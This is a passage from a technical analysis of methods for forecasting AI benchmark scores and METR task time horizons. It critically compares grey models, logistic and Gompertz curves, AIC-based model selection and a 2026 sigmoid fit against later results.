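GM(1,1) beat both ARIMA and the plain Verhulst model on all four data sets. A new grey model with a cosine term did better still, with an RMSE of 0.65 in Portland.

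However, the comparison gives the grey models an advantage, because they adapt to the latest readings at each step, whereas Comert and colleagues estimated the ARIMA coefficients once for each data set and then kept them constant. The study also does not test a naive forecast, which repeats the last value and is hard to beat when the next reading is a minute away, or exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones. The plain and corrected Verhulst models have identical percentage errors, to two decimals, on all nine series, although the correction cuts the RMSE by up to half, so at least some of these figures are probably wrong.

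Zhao and colleagues published enough data to check their forecasts against a simple rule. They forecast China's cumulative COVID-19 cases in January and February 2020 one day ahead, using a Verhulst model and a discrete version of it, each with rolling windows of seven, eight and nine days. The average errors ranged from 1.65% for the discrete model with a nine-day window to 4.72% for the Verhulst model with an eight-day window.

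These averages cover different dates. The nine-day forecasts begin on 29 January, so they miss two days on which errors reached 48%. On the 23 days common to all six models, the Verhulst models' errors average between 2.3% and 2.9%, and the discrete versions' average about 1.6% whatever the window length. A rule that adds today's increase to today's total has an average error of 1.5% on the same days, slightly better than every grey model.

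The estimated ceilings were far less stable than the daily forecasts. Zhao and colleagues' values of a and b for the cases of 23 to 29 January imply a ceiling of about 13,600. The forecast for the next day was 1.3% too low, but the actual count passed this ceiling on 1 February. The seven-day window six days later implied a ceiling of about 83,900, and two windows in mid-February implied no ceiling. Small one-step errors therefore do not show that the estimated ceiling is right, which matters to a benchmark forecaster who wants to know where scores will level off.

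Other comparisons give mixed results:

- *Comparison of ARIMA and GM(1,1) models for prediction of hepatitis B* held back five months of Chinese case numbers. ARIMA forecast them better, even though GM(1,1) had passed its own accuracy checks with a rating of "good". GM(1,1) could not follow the seasonal pattern, a weakness that matters little for benchmark records.
- *On the fit and forecasting performance of grey prediction models* (2013) tested forecasts of the size and quality of China's workforce on later data. GM(1,1) and its rolling version did better than straightforward extrapolation, but a Fourier-corrected version did not.
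- Tang and Chou (2016), in *On the fit and forecasting performance of grey prediction models*, compared grey models with the method of the US National Center for Education Statistics, which combines exponential smoothing with regression. On later data for educational attainment, they found that rolling GM(1,1) "displays promise", and they called for larger comparisons.
- Ma, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *The conformable fractional grey system model*, tested a new grey variant on 21 standard data sets, one to three steps ahead. It beat an older fractional grey model and an autoregressive model, which predicts from past values alone.

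The last of these is the broadest, but its authors were testing their own model and did not compare it with a naive forecast or exponential smoothing. In the concrete data described earlier, a straight line was far more accurate than GM(1,1). Grey models can evidently do well on some short series, but these studies do not show that they generally outperform simple methods.

There is also little support for the idea that grey models outperform machine learning on small samples. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and Grey Models* (He, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) is a survey, despite its title. Its listed contributions are overviews of both families and the formulation of a combined framework, and they don't include a comparison of accuracy.

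### The four-point claim

Many papers repeat the claim that grey models need only four data points. Ma and colleagues trace it to an early report by Deng, in which GM(1,1) made acceptable predictions from four points. Four points are enough to calculate a forecast, but its accuracy depends on the series and on how far ahead the forecast reaches.

Comert and colleagues call four observations sufficient, meaning that four recent traffic readings are enough to forecast the next one. They could check this many times, because their Virginia data alone has 1,440 readings a day for 18 days. A forecaster with four benchmark scores has no earlier forecasts to check and wants to look six months or more ahead.

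Simulations give little reason for confidence. Yang and colleagues generated series from a Verhulst equation with known constants, added noise and repeated the fit 500 times for each setting. The usual grey procedure gave biased estimates even with 101 points. Their alternative, integral matching, appeared unbiased, but with 11 points its estimates varied more than those of the grey procedure. They tested no series shorter than 11 points, and most frontier series are shorter than that.

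Many of these studies report errors on later data as well as the fit, but their methods for choosing among variants are weaker. For each window length, Zhao and colleagues kept whichever of the two models had the lower error on the test days, so those errors tend to understate future error. They then checked the chosen models on two further days, 21 and 22 February, and found errors below 0.5%, but by then the count was rising by less than 1% a day. Comert and colleagues were more careful with their cosine model, tuning its frequency on a single day of California speed data and using the same value everywhere else.

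The number of variants makes the problem worse, because with enough of them, one will match almost any outcome. *Application of a new information priority accumulated grey model with time power* (2019) adds two adjustable constants and ranks its new model first of seven for prediction in its own three case studies. *A Critical Analytical Review of Hybrid Grey Models and Their Applications*, which covers combinations of grey models with other methods, warns of overfitting and a lack of standard protocols for comparing them. In the SWE-bench example, a forecaster who chose a variant after seeing July 2026's score of 97.0% would probably pick the Bernoulli model, which gives 96.1% for October and an impossible 109.5% six months later.

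## Fitting logistic and Gompertz curves to scores

The grey Verhulst and Bernoulli models estimate an S-curve from the gains between scores. A forecaster can instead fit the curve directly to the scores, choosing the constants that bring it closest to them. This method uses the real release dates, so the records don't need to be evenly spaced.

### The two formulas

The logistic curve is

p(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))),

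where p(t) is the score at time t and L is the ceiling. The constant t0 is the date of the inflection point, when the score is half the ceiling. The constant k is the growth rate: far below the ceiling, the score grows by a factor of about e^k per unit of time.

The Gompertz curve is

p(t) = L e^(−e^(−k(t − t0))).

A Gompertz curve has the same three constants as a logistic curve, but its inflection point is at L/e, or 37% of the ceiling L. A logistic score p grows at a relative rate of k(1 − p/L), which stays near k until p is a sizeable share of the ceiling. A Gompertz score grows at a relative rate of k ln(L/p), which starts high and falls from the beginning. A logistic curve takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% of its ceiling as from 50% to 90%, whereas a Gompertz curve takes 57% longer over the second stretch.

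Some analysts add a fourth constant, a floor, for the marks that random guessing earns.

The estimates of k and L depend on each other, so growth rates from two fits with different ceilings are hard to compare. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) avoids the problem by measuring how long an innovation takes to get from one level of adoption to a higher one. The time benchmark scores take to rise from 20% to 80% is a similar measure, and it doesn't require fitting a curve.

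### Why task difficulty can produce an S-curve

Suppose every task has a difficulty, and a model solves all the tasks below its capability. Its score is then the share of tasks easier than that level. If difficulties follow a bell curve and capability rises by one standard deviation a year, successive yearly scores might be 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Capability rises at a constant pace, but the score rises fastest when capability passes through the difficulty range where most tasks lie.

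The shape of the S-curve depends on how task difficulties are distributed. A symmetric, bell-shaped distribution gives a symmetric curve. If difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal, the curve is exactly logistic. A benchmark with a long tail of very hard tasks gives an asymmetric curve closer to the Gompertz.

This argument makes an S-shape plausible, but it assumes that capability rises steadily over time and that the distribution of task difficulty has a single peak. On a benchmark with a group of easy tasks and a group of much harder ones, the score would level off once models solved the easy tasks, then rise again when they began to solve the harder ones.

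Most research on fitting S-curves concerns the spread of technologies. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) lists several causes of that spread. A technology may gain acceptance as its users multiply, until competition for limited resources stops its growth, or later adopters may copy earlier ones. Neither process applies to a benchmark, so findings about which curve fits best may not apply to benchmark scores. Findings about how hard it is to estimate a ceiling do apply, because they follow from the mathematics of the curve.

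### Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve is nearly the exponential

E(t) = L e^(k(t − t0)).

The exact relationship between them is

p(t) = E(t) × (1 − p(t)/L),

so all the information about the ceiling is in the factor 1 − p/L. When the score is a tenth of the ceiling, this factor is 0.9 and the curve is 10% below the exponential. With a ceiling of 100%, the score is 10.0% and the exponential gives 11.1%. The difference of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard error of the score, which is about 1.3 points on a benchmark with 500 tasks.

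In practice the difference is even harder to see, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same scores. A slightly lower growth rate then hides most of the slowdown. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the task as detecting a small shift from one exponential to another. The table shows three curves that start at 2% and reach 10% four steps later.

| Step | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 50% | Exponential |
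|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| 12 | 76.7 | 45.0 | 250.0 |

Over the first five scores, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points, while the standard error of each score is between 0.6 and 1.3 points. No fitting method could identify the right curve from these scores, yet by step 12 the two logistic forecasts differ by more than 30 points.

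A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and a forecaster can often assume that the ceiling is close to that. This removes the largest uncertainty, but the growth rate is still uncertain. If the ceiling is 100% and the forecaster extrapolates only from the scores at steps 0 and 4, sampling error of one standard error either way puts the step-12 forecast anywhere between 60% and 88%.

### Ceilings in technology forecasting

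Technology forecasters have studied how to estimate a curve's ceiling from early data, because they rarely know how large a market will become. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated logistic growth with noise and fitted curves to series that stopped at different stages, using 50 points per series and 10,000 series per stage. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value with a method suited to the noise and about 0.7 times with ordinary non-linear least squares. The middle half of the least-squares estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The median remained too low until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. The method suited to the noise estimated the growth rate without much bias at every stage.

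Wagenvoort also developed a correction for the fitted ceiling. It simulates new series with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures the error in their fitted ceilings, and adjusts the original estimate accordingly. At 5% of the curve, this brings the median estimate close to the true ceiling. But the correction needs good initial estimates of growth and noise. Wagenvoort warns that these become biased when the noise is twice the usual level and the series has 20 points, which is more than most frontier series have.

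*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports a similar pattern in real data for the Bass model, an S-curve in which some people adopt a product independently and others imitate them. Estimated ceilings were often close to the last observed value. Across twelve innovations, a 10% increase in observed adoption went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling, so the estimate kept rising as data came in. More flexible models with extra constants gave less stable estimates. The Verhulst ceiling of 84.5% in the SWE-bench example is an extreme case of a low ceiling estimate, since it is below the last score in the fit.

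*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted logistic will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. It advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. This may overcorrect, since the bias does not always run in the same direction. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) refitted a logistic curve to household solar adoption while removing the latest months one by one. The estimates were stable only when the data extended past the peak in growth. With less data, they were biased in the opposite direction from those in an earlier study.

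Even data from beyond the inflection point give only a rough estimate of the ceiling. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Modis (1994) derived a rule of thumb from some 35,000 simulated fits. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the uncertainty on the ceiling is below 20% at a confidence level of 90%. For a benchmark with a true ceiling of 95%, an uncertainty of 20% means a range from 76% to 114%. But the ceiling must lie between the current record and 100%, so once the record passes 76%, the rule no longer narrows the range.

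Assuming a ceiling is therefore usually better than estimating one. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* plots four curves for the number of accelerators, each with a different assumed ceiling. For a benchmark, a forecaster could assume ceilings of 90%, 95% and 100% and report all three results.

S-curves can still give useful forecasts over long periods. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested them on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead. That accuracy is impressive for solar power, whose final level is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but on a benchmark it could mean forecasting 45% when the actual score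 is 90%.

Their preferred curve lies between the logistic and the Gompertz, with its inflection point at 46% of the ceiling. Wagenvoort reports that, from a 5% start, the logistic had larger errors than this curve at every horizon. The Gompertz was somewhat more accurate at short range, but its forecasts were systematically too low. The sample contains only technologies that reached maturity, so it cannot show how the method performs on ones that failed early.

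Wagenvoort also found that averaging many logistic series with different timings and growth rates produces a curve that looks like a Gompertz curve. A benchmark score is also an average, often over many subjects or kinds of task, so a good Gompertz fit to the overall score does not show that progress on any one kind of task follows that curve.

### Choosing a curve by AIC

AIC, the measure by which Krakauer chose a curve for each of his five frontier series, stands for Akaike information criterion. For n points and k fitted constants, a common form is

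AIC = n ln(MSE) + 2k,

where MSE is the mean squared error of the fit. Lower values are better. A curve with more constants can always get closer to the data, so AIC adds 2 for each constant, and an extra constant has to reduce the error enough to make up for it. Krakauer's S-curves have four constants and his line has two.

| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Selected model |
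|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic, ceiling 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz, ceiling 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic, ceiling 92% |

Most of the differences are small. The logistic and Gompertz curves differ by 0.2 on MMLU and 0.1 on GPQA Diamond, which is too little to choose between them. On HumanEval, the Gompertz curve is only 1.1 better than the logistic, and its ceiling of 104% is impossible. A difference of about 1 is weak evidence even in a large sample.

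On MATH, the logistic curve's AIC is 7.5 higher than the straight line's, although it should be at most 4 higher. A logistic curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling is nearly straight in the middle, so it can match a line arbitrarily closely. Its error should therefore be no larger than the line's, leaving only the AIC penalty of 4 for its two extra constants. The fitting routine probably restricted the constants or stopped before it found the best fit.

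A more general problem is that AIC is too lenient when there are few points for each constant. Statisticians correct for this with

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

For the seven MMLU points, the AICc correction is 2 × 4 × 5/2 = 20 for an S-curve and 2 × 2 × 3/4 = 3 for a line. The corrected values are 45.9 for the logistic and 30.0 for the line, so the line is now chosen instead of the logistic. The logistic's mean squared error on MMLU is about half the line's, but it would have to be about a twentieth of the line's to justify two extra constants under AICc.

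The usual derivation of AICc also counts the size of the errors in k, because it is estimated from the data. This raises k to five for the S-curves and three for the line. The table gives the AICc values with and without this extra constant, using the better of the two S-curves for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | AICc, best S-curve | AICc, line | AICc with error variance, best S-curve | AICc with error variance, line |
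|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.9 | 30.0 | 87.9 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | 52.3 | 45.2 | 61.3 | 49.5 |
| MATH | 53.5 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 42.8 |
| HumanEval | 42.7 | 38.7 | 51.7 | 43.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.0 | 32.0 | 48.7 | 37.6 |

The line has the lower value on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond under the first count, and on all five under the second, which includes the error variance. GPQA Diamond is the strongest case for an S-curve, since the logistic's mean squared error there is about an eighth of the line's. With eight points, that reduction is not enough to give the logistic the lower value when the error variance is counted.

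This means that seven to ten points are too few to support four adjustable constants, not that scores grow in a straight line, which is impossible in the long run. AICc also assumes that errors are independent, but the points in a frontier series are not, because each has to exceed the one before. If the floor is fixed at 0% and the ceiling at 100%, an S-curve needs only two constants, the same as a line, so it carries no extra penalty. Krakauer did not include this version.

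### A straight line in log-odds

With the floor and ceiling set to 0% and 100%, the logistic curve becomes

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t0),

with p written as a fraction. The forecaster converts each score to log-odds, fits a straight line by ordinary regression and converts the result back to a percentage.

Kaliaperumal fitted a logistic curve to 14 SWE-bench Verified scores from October 2024 to July 2026. The odds of solving a task grew by a factor of about 5.8 a year. At that rate, a score of 50% rises to 85% after one year and 97% after two. Release date accounts for 78% of the variation in log-odds (R² = 0.78). Because the data come from mixed sources and span only 22 months, Kaliaperumal presents the 5.8 as an indication of scale, not a stable law.

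The caution is justified, because a single growth rate averages over the slower rise up to April 2026 and the jump that followed.

Converting scores to log-odds also magnifies noise near the ceiling. On 500 tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.09 at a score of 50% and 0.26 at 97%, yet ordinary regression gives both points equal weight. The choice of ceiling also matters more at high scores. If 2% of the tasks were faulty and the real ceiling were 98%, the transformed value for a score of 97% would be 4.6 instead of 3.5.

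### The example series compared

The log-odds line for the four scores from October 2024 to April 2026, treated as equally spaced, rises by 0.558 per half-year. This multiplies the odds by 1.75 every half-year, or by about 3 a year. Kaliaperumal's figure is higher mainly because it includes the scores from July 2026.

The next table compares this forecast with a straight line through the scores, the earlier GM(1,1) forecasts, a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90%. The July 2026 forecasts are half a step after April. The fit error is averaged over the last three fitted scores because GM(1,1) automatically matches the first.

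| Method | Fit error (points) | July 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.4 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 110.3 | 121.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 2.5 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 2.3 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| GM(1,1) | 0.8 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 107.8 |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 2.3 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Actual record | – | 97.0 | at least 97.0 | at least 97.0 | at least 97.0 |

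Every forecast for July 2026 is too low. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% doesn't reach 97.0% until October 2027, fifteen months after Claude Opus 5 did. Since a record can't fall, that curve's forecasts for October 2026 and April 2027 are already too low.

The straight line has the worst fit but comes closest in July, missing by 3.6 points, while GM(1,1) has by far the best fit and misses by 9.0. This is little reason to use the line, because it predicts scores above 100% soon after October 2026.

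With the same ceiling, the logistic and Gompertz curves here differ by less than a point at every date. The choice of ceiling matters far more, and choosing it by fit would give the wrong answer. A ceiling of 90% fits the known scores slightly better than one of 100%, but the record passed 90% within three months.

This table doesn't reliably rank the methods, because moving the test back by one step reverses their order. When fitted to only the first three scores, the straight line forecasts 93.9% for April 2026, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% forecasts 87.5%, and the Gompertz curve forecasts 86.5%. The actual score was 85.1%. The line therefore has the largest error of the three in April and the smallest in July. It happened to do well in July because it was the steepest forecast and progress had just sped up.

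The uncertainty is also too wide for one outcome to refute any of these curves. With four scores and two fitted constants, a standard 95% prediction interval for the logistic forecast in July 2026 runs from 65% to 97.2%, and the actual score of 97.0% is just inside it. A fair comparison would need many benchmarks and several starting dates for each, because an unexpected change in one series affects every method's error, so the errors are not independent.

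### Stacked logistic curves

A single S-curve has one period of fast growth, but benchmark records often have more. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 record series by shape. The series came from 654 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with results up to mid-2022. Scores rose fairly steadily in 460 series, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in 241 (22%). The method placed every series in one of these three groups, so some may fit badly, but the size of the last group suggests that a jump after a long pause was not rare.

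The usual answer is to add several logistic curves together, one for each breakthrough:

p(t) = c + h1/(1 + e^(−k1(t − t1))) + h2/(1 + e^(−k2(t − t2))) + …

Here c is the floor, and each wave has its own height h, growth rate k and midpoint. When one wave levels off, the next raises the score further. On a benchmark, the sum of the floor and the heights cannot exceed 100%.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits this model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems between 1950 and 2023. The series has 60 points, which are counts rather than benchmark scores. With three waves, the model had an AIC of 168.6, against 371.1 for a single logistic curve, so the extra constants clearly improved the fit. But a log-periodic power law, which is a quite different formula, had almost the same AIC, 168.9. The data therefore support a more complicated curve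 than a single logistic, but they don't show that the curve is made up of logistic waves.

Jin and colleagues forecast that the current wave, the third, will grow fastest around 2024 and fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. That forecast depends on the third wave's ceiling, and each wave's ceiling is hard to estimate from that wave's early data. By their estimates, the data cover only about 42% of the third wave, less than the half that Modis's rule requires for an accuracy of 20%. Having 60 points does not help much, because most describe the earlier waves.

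For benchmark scores, the number of constants is a more immediate obstacle. Each wave needs three, so a curve with two waves and a floor needs seven. Krakauer's longest frontier series have ten points. With ten points, the AICc correction is 56 for seven constants, compared with 8 for four. The two-wave curve would need a mean squared error more than 200 times smaller than the four-constant curve's to have the lower AICc. With eight points, the correction for seven constants is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

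If we assume that the floor is 0% and the two heights add up to 100%, five constants remain: one height, two growth rates and two midpoints. The SWE-bench example has five scores, counting the one from July 2026, so a two-wave curve could pass through all of them, with a first wave that slows in 2025 and a second that begins in 2026. Such a curve would look convincing, but no data would be left to test it.

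In April 2026, the forecaster had no clear data on the second wave, so could not have estimated its height, speed or timing. A stacked curve can describe a breakthrough after it has shown up in the scores, but to forecast one, the forecaster has to assume how often breakthroughs happen and how large they are, using figures from other benchmarks.

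## Exponential or S-shaped growth in task time horizons

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it eventually flattens however fast AI models improve. To avoid this, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, designed a measure with no upper limit called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers argued from METR's data that this growth might already be slowing, and nine months of later results are now available to check their curve.

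### From success rates to a horizon

METR first needs tasks of known length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program can mark. METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

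An AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also gives the length at which the model succeeds with any other probability p:

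h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

A model with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6 solves about 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

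The formula also links horizons to benchmark scores. If h grows exponentially and β stays the same, ln h rises linearly over time, and so do the log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length. The score on a benchmark of tasks of that length then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. With β = 0.6, a horizon doubling time of seven months roughly doubles the odds of success each year, and a doubling time of 3.6 months quadruples them. An S-shaped score and an exponential horizon can therefore describe the same progress, and the dispute is about whether the horizon itself will level off.

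### The exponential trend

To find the trend, METR takes the models that set records and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

ln h = a + b × (release date).

The doubling time is ln 2 / b. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put it at around seven months over the previous six years, so horizons more than tripled each year.

METR compared the exponential with a straight line in raw minutes and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a logistic trend because it sees no sign of slowing and because ceilings fitted to early data are unstable, as the previous section showed. These are good reasons to distrust a fitted ceiling but weaker reasons to prefer the exponential, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would fit just as well.

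If anything, growth sped up. When METR (2026) released a larger task suite in January, it reported doubling times on the original suite of 196 days for the whole period, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On a logistic curve, doubling times only lengthen. Horizons may also have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, considers this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how fast such growth would be.

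### The February 2026 sigmoid

METR's original analysis had considered a sigmoid, or S-curve, and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, repeated the exercise with newer data and got a very different answer. They used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms:

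h = γ σ(δ1 d + δ2),

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Only three of the 15 models are later than that, so the evidence for a slowdown rests on very few points.

On METR's figures, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes seven weeks before the inflection point, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes five weeks after it. The curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes. That is only 16% above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, the last record in the fit. Fitted ceilings for the spread of new products were also often close to the last observation.

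Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation for the shape. In their account, base models first improved as developers scaled up data and model size, and then levelled off. A second technology, training models to reason step by step, arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and kept overall progress going. Their second model multiplies the two:

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d)).

Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is included only for models trained to reason. If each follows a logistic curve, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability was due to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The combined projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

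To show why a run of breakthroughs could look exponential, Ge and colleagues analyze a product of k identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. This resembles the stacked logistic curves of the previous section, except that the curves are multiplied instead of added. They prove that the product grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection point, where x is time, and that its growth rate drops by about one unit each time a component levels off. After the last component levels off, the product does too.

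The theorem fits METR's data imperfectly. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve slows throughout, so a product of logistic curves can never speed up, but METR's doubling time shortened after 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids this conflict because reasoning ability starts contributing partway through and can add a late burst of growth.

### Squared minutes and logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by the mean squared error of their fitted horizons. The table adds the RMSE, in minutes, and the number of constants that describe each trend.

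| Curve | Constants | Mean squared error | RMSE (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 3 | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 6 | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Base × reasoning, splines | 14 | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 6 | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

The sigmoid's error is about a twelfth of the METR exponential's, but the gap isn't decisive because both errors were measured on the same 15 models used to fit the constants. The sigmoid also has one more constant, though this matters less than the choice of error measure, because one extra constant could hardly explain a twelvefold difference.

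Squared error in minutes gives the newest models almost all the weight. A 20% miss is 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but about one minute for the original GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, so the first miss counts roughly a thousand times as much after squaring. The two misses count equally when error is measured in logarithms. METR fitted its exponential to minimise error in logarithms, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, the measure used in the table. An exponential fitted to raw minutes would have an error no higher than the 339.93 of METR's exponential, but the comparison doesn't include one.

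The sigmoid fits poorly by METR's standard. If a logistic curve has a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point in June 2025, and passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. That is only 5.3 minutes too low, about the same as the sigmoid's typical error, but it is too low by a factor of about 50.

Another row of the table shows that these errors are weak evidence about the shape of growth. The version with two exponentials reduces to METR's exponential when γ2 is zero, so fitting it to minimise squared error in minutes could not have given a larger error than METR's. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the pass-or-fail results on individual tasks.

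Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. METR gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a confidence interval of 81 to 411 minutes, about a factor of two either way. With an interval that wide, an RMSE of 5 minutes is not meaningfully better than one of 18. But logarithms also let models from 2019 and 2020 influence the slope as much as recent ones, which makes a recent change of pace harder to see.

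Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the curves are fitted to minimise different things, and they note that all their results are in-sample. They also say that multiplying base and reasoning ability needs much more validation, and that a model with two components leaves out other causes of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their work as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". The paper's evidence justifies this position, but not the abstract's stronger claim that the data does not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

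### The plateau against later results

METR had already published some estimates above the ceiling when the paper came out. In December 2025, it reported a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models in the fit. The following January, it raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 using its larger task suite. These results were weak evidence against the sigmoid because their confidence intervals, 110 to 1,268 minutes and 117 to 480 minutes, both included 200 minutes.

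Much clearer evidence came on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is well above three hours and 20 minutes. It is also above the base-times-reasoning projection, which was then still close to METR's long-run trend. That trend, extended from 173 minutes in November 2025, gives about four hours for February.

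*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 27-hour horizon is eight times the sigmoid's ceiling. The table compares this result with three forecasts a year ahead, all starting from the November 2025 horizon of 173 minutes. The two exponential forecasts use the doubling times METR published in January 2026.

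| Forecast for November 2026 | Hours | Miss (hours) | 27 hours divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid ceiling | 3.3 | 23.7 too low | 8.1 |
| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 10.5 | 16.5 too low | 2.6 |
| Exponential, doubling every 109 days | 29.6 | 2.6 too high | 0.9 |

METR's original exponential was also far too low. The forecast based on growth since 2024 came close, but the right period is easy to pick in hindsight. METR also measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so part of the change may come from the test. In January 2026, Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a forecast that allowed for faster recent growth. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, but the November figure falls well inside her January range.

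These results refute the fitted sigmoid, which has an inflection point in June 2025 and a ceiling of about 200 minutes. They don't rule out a later, higher plateau, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of, say, 1,000 hours would still be nearly exponential at 27 hours.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just when someone analyses it. His other examples are United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates were about to stabilise and official forecasts that solar installation was about to level off. Forecasters repeated both predictions year after year while the trends continued. He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often predicted slowdowns happen.

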